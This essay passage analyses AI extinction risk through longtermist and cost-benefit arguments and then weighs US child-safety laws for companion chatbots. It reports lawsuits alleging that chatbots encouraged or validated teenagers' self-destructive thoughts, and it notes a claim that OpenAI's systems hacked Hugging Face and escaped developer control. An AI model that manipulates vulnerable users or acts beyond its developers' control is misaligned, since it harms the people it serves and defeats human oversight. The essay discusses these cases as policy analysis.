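Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models pose no such threat, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed Coxon, writing in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

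This is good evidence that some of the people who issue these warnings mean them. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since people who already thought AI extremely powerful may be more likely to take such jobs. Sincere fear can also serve a company's interests. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe that no one else will act responsibly, and that they must therefore get there first. He drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear and suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

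If Hubinger's 10% is right, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive is 800 million. That figure alone doesn't justify any particular budget for safety research, since Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for solving the problem.

### The longtermist argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms usually used to study these dangers. *High risk, low reward*, discussed below, quotes his 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Under this definition, a permanent and drastic loss of potential would qualify even if people survived, but a disaster that killed 99% of humanity might not, because the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier argued that a war killing everyone would be many times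 worse than one killing 99%, since it would also prevent all later lives.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, developed this thought into a general argument that starts from the number of people who might live. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives a deliberately low estimate. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With 10 billion lives in each century, that makes 10¹⁷ lives. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think the expected number should be at least 10²⁴, because people might settle in space or create digital minds.

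The next premise is moral. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Many people would agree that burying poison that will injure a child in 200 years is no better than burying poison that will injure one tomorrow. The best-known argument about extinction also assumes that future lives will on average be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. Someone can consistently care about not poisoning future children but see no loss in children never being conceived. For that person, extinction is terrible mainly because of what happens to the people who die.

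The argument also requires that people today can predictably change the distant future. Most policies can't, because their effects fade or become impossible to foresee. Preventing extinction is an exception because extinction is irreversible, so preventing it now may make a difference for as long as humanity survives.

Greaves and MacAskill conclude that in the most important decisions people face today, the best option is the one that is best for the far future. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen identifies a "Stakes Principle" behind the further step from what is best to what people ought to do. The principle holds that when enough is at stake, rights, promises and the freedom to favour one's own projects tend to become insignificant in comparison. Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting it. A government that rejects it could agree that reducing extinction risk would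 do the most good and still deny that this entitles it to neglect people with claims against it.

### What a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth

Suppose that a policy lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. Its expected benefit depends on who counts:

| Who counts | Number of people | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People now living in the United States | 340 million | 340,000 |
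| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Future people, on the low estimate | 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ (100 billion) |

At $13 million for each statistical life, the American lives alone are worth about $4.4 trillion. Even an official who counts only living Americans therefore has a reason to pay a great deal for such a policy, if anyone can offer it. Including future people makes the benefit 12,500 times as large as counting only people alive today worldwide.

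The longtermist standard makes more difference when a policy reduces the risk only very slightly. Cutting the risk by one in a billion would save eight expected lives among people now alive, which would not justify a large programme. On the longtermist count, it would save 100,000 expected lives.

### The case without future people

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that governments should leave the longtermist argument out of their calculations, although Thornley helped to write one of its main defences. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, uses the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over a century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over time, these estimates imply that each American has about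 a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then assess a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their estimate of the benefit is more cautious than the table's. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by only five-ninths of that reduction. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 expected lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used in 2021. They discount this by 7% a year, as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, and still get $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans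 already alive.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgment. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they allot AI at most about $10 billion. Using their cautious values, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate even slightly seriously will probably find this plausible, provided the work doesn't make matters worse by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner.

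In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) arrives at a far larger budget for AI. He values an American life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his main case, AI poses a one-time 1% extinction risk after ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average optimum is 8.1%, although it is zero in 33.1% of them. It is also zero in the main case if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. All of these figures exclude benefits to future people.

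The spending percentages recommended in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high by its own figures. With GDP per head at $85,000, spending 15.8% for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. With all ten years of cost counted, the first $850 per person would reduce risk by an amount worth about $350, and the best level of spending in the main case would be zero. That result is no more reliable, since it would change if the spending were three times as effective.

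The larger disagreement is over how much spending would reduce the risk. The $400 billion package is about 1.4% of a year's US GDP. In Jones's main case, that much spending would cut the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction at least 20 times as large from a package that also covers pandemics and nuclear war. They have in mind cheap measures that governments have neglected, whereas Jones assumes a general rate at which money reduces risk. The case for the priority on behalf of people now alive is therefore strong if cheap remedies for AI risk exist and doubtful otherwise.

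Shulman and Thornley oppose governments going further for the sake of future people. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They argue that going further would also add little safety, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each later one adds less. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, which would hardly benefit people now alive. If longtermists could persuade each American to contribute $5 a year, they would raise $1.65 billion annually for such refuges.

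### Whether the danger ever passes

The table credits a policy with all the lives that could follow if humanity avoids extinction. But people who survive this century may die out in the next. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, the expected number of future centuries is

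0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

Now suppose that somebody removes this century's risk entirely but can't affect later ones. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, and the sum becomes 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, which is one century more than before. Removing this century's risk would also add only one century if the risk were 0.1% per century, although humanity could then expect to last 999 centuries even without this intervention.

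The higher the expected risk in later centuries, the less a fixed-size cut in extinction risk is worth. Its value in centuries is its size divided by the risk per century. At a constant 20% risk, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005 centuries, or six months of human existence. With 10 billion lives per century, that is 50 million lives, one two-thousandth of the figure in the table. Preventing extinction would still be extremely valuable, but it would no longer automatically outweigh everything else.

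Thorstad considers several ways to restore the larger number. If each century is more valuable than the last, because more people live in it or live better, the benefit grows. But even if value rises with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, without any growth in value, is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

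The most promising reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will fall once people learn to control new technologies. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points now is worth a century, or 10 billion lives. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is poor, but a longtermist doesn't need to be sure of it. A one-in-ten chance that the danger will fall that far makes the cut worth about a billion lives. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, similarly quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

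This reply considerably weakens Thorstad's conclusion, but it also shows that applying the longtermist standard requires a forecaster to estimate not only this decade's danger but also whether a safe period will follow and how safe it will be. The figure of 10¹⁴ is based on a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. If risk is constant, even that small chance requires a risk of no more than about one in 1.4 million per century.

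### Uncertain probabilities and tiny chances

Nobody can check an extinction forecast against a record of past extinctions. Shulman and Thornley admit that their figures for AI are the most speculative of the three, and that researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly with small changes in how the questions were worded. They reply that a decision often depends only on whether the risk exceeds some low value. If a measure is worthwhile at a risk of 0.5%, it is worthwhile whether the true risk is 2% or 10%.

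That is a good answer to doubts about the size of the danger, but doubts about a measure's effect are harder to answer, because an error there can turn a benefit into a harm. Founding a safety-minded company might lower the risk by putting careful people in charge of the most advanced models, or raise it by adding another competitor to a race. Coxon and his former colleagues seem to disagree about which is true, and multiplying by 10¹⁴ lives raises the stakes of their disagreement without showing who is right.

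Critics can also accept the numbers but object to how longtermists use them. Suppose a health agency can either save 50,000 people for certain or spend the same money on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. On the low estimate of the future, the project saves 100,000 expected lives, so maximizing expected lives saved would mean letting the 50,000 die. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such calculations "fanaticism". Longtermists can reply that a 10% chance of extinction is not tiny. But an official has to judge one agency's extra spending, and the chance that this spending prevents extinction may still be tiny. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Shulman and Thornley recommend, mostly avoids the problem by leaving out the enormous number of possible future lives.

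### Who chooses the assumptions

In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group was setting the terms for studying existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint, criticising wealthy parties in the global North for reducing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering.

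A group's membership matters when its claims depend on value judgments as well as facts. It has no bearing on whether an estimate of the chance that a model helps someone make a virus is true, and specialists may well judge that chance better than a representative assembly. But the longtermist calculation also includes choices that no experiment can settle, such as whether an unborn person counts as much as a living one, and whether permanent stagnation belongs in the same category as extinction. The first choice alone can multiply a policy's value by thousands. If a few people with similar views make that choice and then present the total as an expert finding, everyone else loses the chance to object to a judgment they are as competent to make as the experts.

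The 2023 signatories were more varied than this charge suggests, and they didn't have to be longtermists to sign. Cremer and Kemp's objection applies more strongly to a budget based on 10¹⁴ future lives than to a call for attention that a self-interested citizen could also support.

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions, either about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite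 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

Extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The results for immediate harms were as follows; a positive number means that people who had read about extinction rated those harms higher than the control group did:

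| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points fits the distraction charge. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of a random one. The increases are mostly weak too, and only the +0.18 remains statistically significant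 after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title's claim that distraction does not happen.

The experiments also measured attitudes after a single set of headlines, not how institutions allocate resources. A participant can worry more about both extinction and biased hiring, but an agency with 100 staff can't assign the same 30 people full-time to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, a researcher would have to compare staffing, grants and legislative time before and after governments took up extinction risk, and estimate what they would have done otherwise. Alarm about extinction might take investigators away from present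 harms, but it might also lead a parliament to fund an agency that deals with both.

If crowding out does occur, it probably happens more through officials and funders than through the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. But a campaign that persuades few voters could still influence a minister who meets the heads of AI companies.

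### Judging the statement

Under the expected-harm standard, the signatories were right to ask for serious attention to extinction. Their sentence doesn't justify spending any particular sum, because there is much better evidence that informed people fear the danger than that a given programme would reduce it. Looking for cheap remedies and testing them would be a sensible early use of public money. If the danger is near Hubinger's estimate and no remedy turns up, the same standard supports restricting what companies may build.

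A longtermist might find the statement too modest because it places AI risk "alongside" nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk over a century at 10% for AI and about 0.1% for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could recover. On those estimates, "alongside" understates the priority of AI, unless the danger will stay high in every later century. In that case humanity's expected future is short, and it loses much of its special weight.

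The procedural standard gives little basis for objecting to a petition. The signatories publicly put their names to a sentence that bound nobody, which people in a democracy are free to do. A government would need a mandate to adopt their ranking, and would find it especially hard to get one for a strongly longtermist budget, which Shulman and Thornley expect most citizens to reject.

Since extinction would affect everyone, a few hundred prominent signatories can't satisfy the representation standard. The Americans and Britons in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and people in other countries might rank them differently. Future people are harder to represent because they can't attend a consultation or dismiss whoever claims to speak for them. A parliament could appoint a guardian for their interests, but the guardian would have to guess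 what they want.

On the rights-based standard, the 10¹¹ future lives carry little weight, because people who never exist have no rights to violate. When each person is considered separately, the 8 million expected lives among people now alive become a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in each person's risk of death. That is a small benefit compared with the injury to someone whom an AI system is harming today. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that moral views that limit the adding up of small claims remain a problem for strong longtermism. But if Hubinger is right, a handful of companies are preparing to expose every living person to a chance of death above 10% without asking them. That would be a grave wrong to each person, and a defender of rights would not need to count future lives to demand that governments stop it.

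## Child safety laws for chatbots and priority for present victims

American legislators have given much of their attention to teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots. These victims are known, whereas nobody can name the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Many people feel that known victims should come first even if a larger danger lies elsewhere. The usual defence of that feeling is the rights-based standard, but it supports only part of what American politicians have done on the victims' behalf.

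### From two lawsuits to hundreds of bills

A companion chatbot is a program that plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His family sued, claiming that the chatbot had encouraged him. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled with the family and has closed its open-ended chats to users under 18.

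In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot he confided in, had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied the allegations and blamed misuse of its product. More suits followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed in October 2026. The claims in these suits are allegations, and a case that settles ends before a court decides what caused the death.

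In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information on how they test the safety of their companion chatbots, limit children's use and warn parents. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies, Snap, xAI and Instagram, which Meta owns. The orders were part of a study, not a prosecution, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that such studies often take years to produce a report.

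The California State Assembly passed SB 243 in the same week. The bill's author said it would make chatbot operators adopt safeguards and give families a right to sue, the journalist Ben Lennett reported. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, according to a count that Tulfo and Liu cite. They say the lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt these bills.

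The newer laws go further. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) describes a September 2026 California law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in October. From January 2027, it bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including pretending to have feelings, flattering them and encouraging secrecy. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults.

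Congress has enacted much less. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots that simulate relationships with minors, but the full Senate has not voted on it. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, a wider package on children's safety online, by 266 votes to 117. The Senate's rival bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against specified harms. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, arguing that platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid liability.

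### What the executive order spared

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It names one law as an example of what is wrong with them, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and argues that this law may force AI models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. People often describe the order as sparing child-safety laws. That is true of only one of its provisions:

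| What the order directs | Exception for child safety |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | No |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | No |
| Withholding some broadband money, and possibly other grants, from states with such laws | No |
| Steps by two federal agencies towards overriding state rules on AI disclosure and outputs | No |
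| A proposal to Congress for a law that overrides state AI laws | Yes |

The order also lists protecting children among the aims of a future national framework, so the administration may never sue over a law like SB 243. But the order doesn't bar such a suit, which helps to explain why *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, from the campaign group PACT, attacked it on parents' behalf.

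In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposal for national AI legislation. The proposal would let states keep enforcing laws "of general applicability" that protect children (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A statute written only for chatbots might not qualify.

Colorado's law never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general said after a federal lawsuit that he would not enforce it that summer. The state replaced it in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated systems used for "consequential decisions". The privacy group EPIC says companies using such systems no longer have to run risk-management programmes.

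Federal pressure only partly explains this. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists it as one cause, along with a broader worry about overregulation that had also reached the EU. Colorado's legislators had already tried and failed to amend the law twice in 2025, before Trump signed the order.

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. Its example was Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had repealed two months earlier. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the agency can't override state laws that Congress has not overridden.

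Child safety has become part of the bargaining over state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on those laws. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* describes talks in June 2026 over a package that would combine children's online safety bills with limits on state AI regulation, one of the industry's main goals in Washington. The limits under discussion were narrower than the moratorium and would override only state laws on subjects the package covers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports a September draft that would override state AI laws in return for a federal duty of care on AI companies.

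### Claims that belong to individuals

The rights-based standard is hard to reconcile with adding up benefits and harms across people, because each claim belongs to a particular person. If a company is manipulating a teenager and a regulator ignores it, the regulator wrongs that teenager, however much good it does for others.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known way of weighing such claims without adding them up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. To test a principle, one compares the strongest complaint any single person would have against it with the strongest complaint any single person would have against the alternative. Complaints from different people do not combine into a bigger one.

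In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on a worker in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the worker is suffering. Someone who adds up harms has to say that the worker should wait if enough people are watching.

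This method would justify considerable inconvenience to protect a child. If every adult had to prove their age before using a companion chatbot, each would lose a few minutes and a little privacy, and no number of such losses would outweigh a death. However, Biometric Update reports that Senator Edward Markey, who voted for the Kids Online Safety Act in committee, still worries that it could be used against LGBTQ+ young people. A teenager who lost the only place where he could safely ask about his sexuality would have a stronger complaint than an adult who had to prove his age.

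Scanlon does favor the larger group when the claims on each side are equally serious. If a rescuer could save either one stranger or two others and ignored the numbers, the second of the two could fairly object that his presence had made no difference. Some later philosophers extend this to claims that are nearly as serious. On their view, enough people losing a leg could outweigh one death, but no number of people with headaches could.

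Threshold views also set a limit on rights. They hold that a right can't be overridden for ordinary gains in the total good, but can be when enough is at stake. It might be wrong to abandon one child's claim to save five people, but permissible to do so to save a million. This fits what most people believe, but it is hard to say where the threshold lies. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander points out that if it lies at 1,000 lives, a 1,000th person in danger makes permissible what was forbidden for the sake of 999. A defender can reply that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. That seems fair, but it doesn't help an official whose case falls near the threshold.

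Many defenders of rights also distinguish a duty to stop and repair a wrong from a duty to lower a risk. If a company's chatbot is manipulating a boy, the company owes it to him to stop and to compensate him. He or his parents can demand this, and the company cannot refuse because the money would do more good elsewhere. The government owes the public as a whole a duty to lower the risk of cyberattacks, but it may choose among programmes, and a citizen usually cannot demand a particular one.

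SB 243 fits this distinction well because it lets families sue. New York's law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who could secure damages or have a chatbot shut down but must also choose which violations to pursue.

### Known and unknown victims

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a named girl who needs an operation, but will hardly notice if a cut in hospital funding causes a few more deaths. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested a version of this in 2007. People who read about one hungry girl in Mali donated an average of $2.38 of the $5 they had just earned, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman found no such difference in a much larger replication, so the effect of a name and a photograph on donors may be weaker than is widely believed.

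In *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, philosophers, lawyers and economists debate whether people *should* favour known victims. The question is hard partly because known victims usually differ from unknown ones in several ways at once. The danger to them tends to be more certain and more urgent, and it falls heavily on one person instead of being spread thinly across many. These differences might matter morally, even though having a photograph of the victim does not.

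In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends a version of Scanlon's approach in which a person's complaint about a harm is weaker the less likely that harm is to happen to them. Vaccination shows why this is attractive. Suppose a vaccine protects a million children from a disabling disease but will kill one of them, and nobody can know which. The vaccine looks wrong if we judge it afterwards, because the child who died has a stronger complaint than any child who might have been disabled. Frick thinks we should judge it beforehand, when every child has good reason to want it.

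The same discount gives known victims priority. Suppose a regulator can either save one named girl who will otherwise die, or remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 from each of a million teenagers. The second programme would save ten lives on average. Frick's method discounts each teenager's claim to one 100,000th of the girl's, so hers is by far the strongest. But Frick treats justifiability to each person as only part of morality, and concern for the total benefit can sometimes outweigh it.

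In the 2015 collection, Michael Otsuka objects to this kind of discounting. Several of the million teenagers will almost certainly die if the regulator saves the girl. Each of them will lose as much as she would have, even though nobody can name them yet. If their complaints are as strong as hers, the regulator can decide by the number of people on each side, and should save the ten.

Otsuka's argument is more convincing when the risk only looks evenly spread. Some teenagers are already in crisis when they open a chatbot, and a regulator that assigns every teenager the same small risk does so because it doesn't know which ones they are. Preferring known victims then seems to be partly a bias. That preference is easier to defend when everyone really does face the same small chance of harm, as in the vaccine case.

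Companion chatbot laws such as SB 243 protect children whom nobody can yet name, not the known victims who inspired them, such as Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The boys' parents have a claim to an answer, and to compensation if a company was at fault, and that claim belongs in court. Giving priority to known victims is therefore a reason to support the lawsuits, but the laws need a different justification, such as a duty to stop a practice that is still wronging children.

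### The argument against distant dangers

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published an influential argument for giving priority to present victims. They were replying to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from the choices of people and companies. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they called for rules on transparency and accountability.

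Their reply combines a point about timing with a point about responsibility, and the rights-based standard depends more on responsibility. An earthquake may hurt people today without violating anyone's rights, whereas a company that recklessly builds something deadly wrongs the people it endangers, even if the danger is ten years away.

The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch developed the argument further. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but not as the sole focus. They object to calculations in which future generations outweigh every present concern, when the probabilities used are personal judgments about unprecedented events. They also object that these calculations leave out human dignity because it is hard to measure. They prefer to put rights first.

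This is a good objection to the strong longtermism of Greaves and MacAskill, but it is less effective against Shulman and Thornley, who found cheap measures against catastrophe worthwhile even without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also suggest that rights violations could erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and that this path to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI. They concede that the bias they suspect in longtermist work needs empirical research. Until someone does that research, their comparison of the two paths is also a judgment about an unprecedented event.

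They add that AI companies are comfortable discussing extinction risk because it doesn't threaten their business. That argument was more plausible in 2025. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes a separate federal investigation, opened in 2026, that will probably examine harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. By then, OpenAI's systems had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, so loss of control, which critics once contrasted with present harms, now has victims too.

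### Who else has rights

People who might die in a catastrophe have as much right to life as people whom a chatbot endangers. Frick's method can even give priority to the claims of those at risk from a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots cause the death of one teenage user in a million each year. Preventing all of these deaths would lower an average teenage user's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 over a decade. A policy that cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points over the same decade would lower that user's risk by 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times as much. This comparison doesn't add up risks across people. The chatbot rules could still come first for teenagers in acute danger, or because companies are wronging their users now, but not merely because the rules concern rights.

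Future people are a harder case. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) warn that fear of extinction can seem to justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today. They also hold that people who never exist are not wronged. But that doesn't apply to a girl who will be born in 2040, because she will have rights once she is born. If companies leave her a world full of weapons that AI made easy to build, she may have a complaint against them.

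Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so the girl might never have been born under a safer policy. She therefore can't easily complain that the reckless one made her worse off. Some philosophers answer that others can violate a person's rights even if she would not have existed had they acted differently. Without some answer of this kind, the rights-based standard will leave out most harm to later generations.

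The standard is also easy to apply selectively. A child's death moves almost everyone, and politicians of both parties gain by acting. But a woman may not know that a hiring program rejected her, and opponents can describe the law that protects her as ideology. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the executive order, wants federal law to distinguish protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

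A respectable argument for putting children first is that they can't protect themselves as adults can, and that a parent whose child has died has a graver complaint than an applicant who has lost out on a job. The administration could add that a law which makes a model distort its answers would wrong other people. If Colorado's law did that, the people misled or passed over as a result would have claims too.

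But a government has to put the more serious complaint first only when it can't help both groups. Colorado could protect teenagers from chatbots and applicants from biased software at the same time. When federal lawyers challenge an anti-discrimination law, they use scarce staff to remove a protection without making any child safer. The worry about distorted answers would support narrowing the law to exclude them, but it doesn't justify dropping the whole duty to prevent discrimination unless other laws protect applicants equally well. Existing civil-rights law still forbids much of this discrimination, but it mostly leaves applicants to discover and prove it.

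### Verdicts on the child-safety laws

A defender of rights should therefore support the chatbot laws if companies are in fact wronging children, and should want the courts to decide whether companies wronged the two boys. She should oppose a deal that secures these laws in exchange for removing protections for job applicants.

The representation standard gives a mixed result. Bereaved parents have had an effective voice. In June 2026, White House staff met children's online safety groups, according to Biometric Update. Teenagers can't vote. In a survey that Tulfo and Liu cite, one in three teenagers said they had turned to chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. Under New York's law, some of them would lose something they value, and legislators should have asked them about it. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them can hardly organise.

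The state laws meet a procedural standard, since elected legislatures passed them and courts can strike them down. Colorado's repeal does too. It had broad bipartisan support (CBS News, 2026), although legislators who vote under threat of a federal lawsuit are less free than usual. The executive order is more doubtful. A president may ask courts to test state laws, but this president was using lawsuits and funding conditions to pursue much of what the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1.

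The expected-harm standard is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows how many children chatbots have harmed. The lawsuits allege at least a single-digit number of deaths, and many families never sue. In the survey, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, which would be about 15 million Americans aged 13 to 17. If chatbots caused one death per million users a year, a rate invented for illustration, 15 of these teenagers would die each year. At $13 million per death, that is a loss of $195 million a year, so a law that prevented half the deaths would be worth about $100 million a year before counting any lesser harm. Rules as simple as a crisis protocol could well cost less than that. That could justify early attention even though the experts in the Delphi study ranked overreliance on AI, the nearest category, low for severity.

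The net effect on deaths could also be the reverse, because chatbots may keep some lonely teenagers alive. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people in a week, most of them presumably adults. If better replies saved one in 10,000 of them, 120 people would live. An official who wanted to prevent the most deaths would probably start with how chatbots respond to people in crisis, adults as well as minors. A longtermist would expect this to have little effect on the distant future, unless Loi and colleagues are right that neglecting rights eventually weakens the institutions responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

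## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi and the question of who is represented

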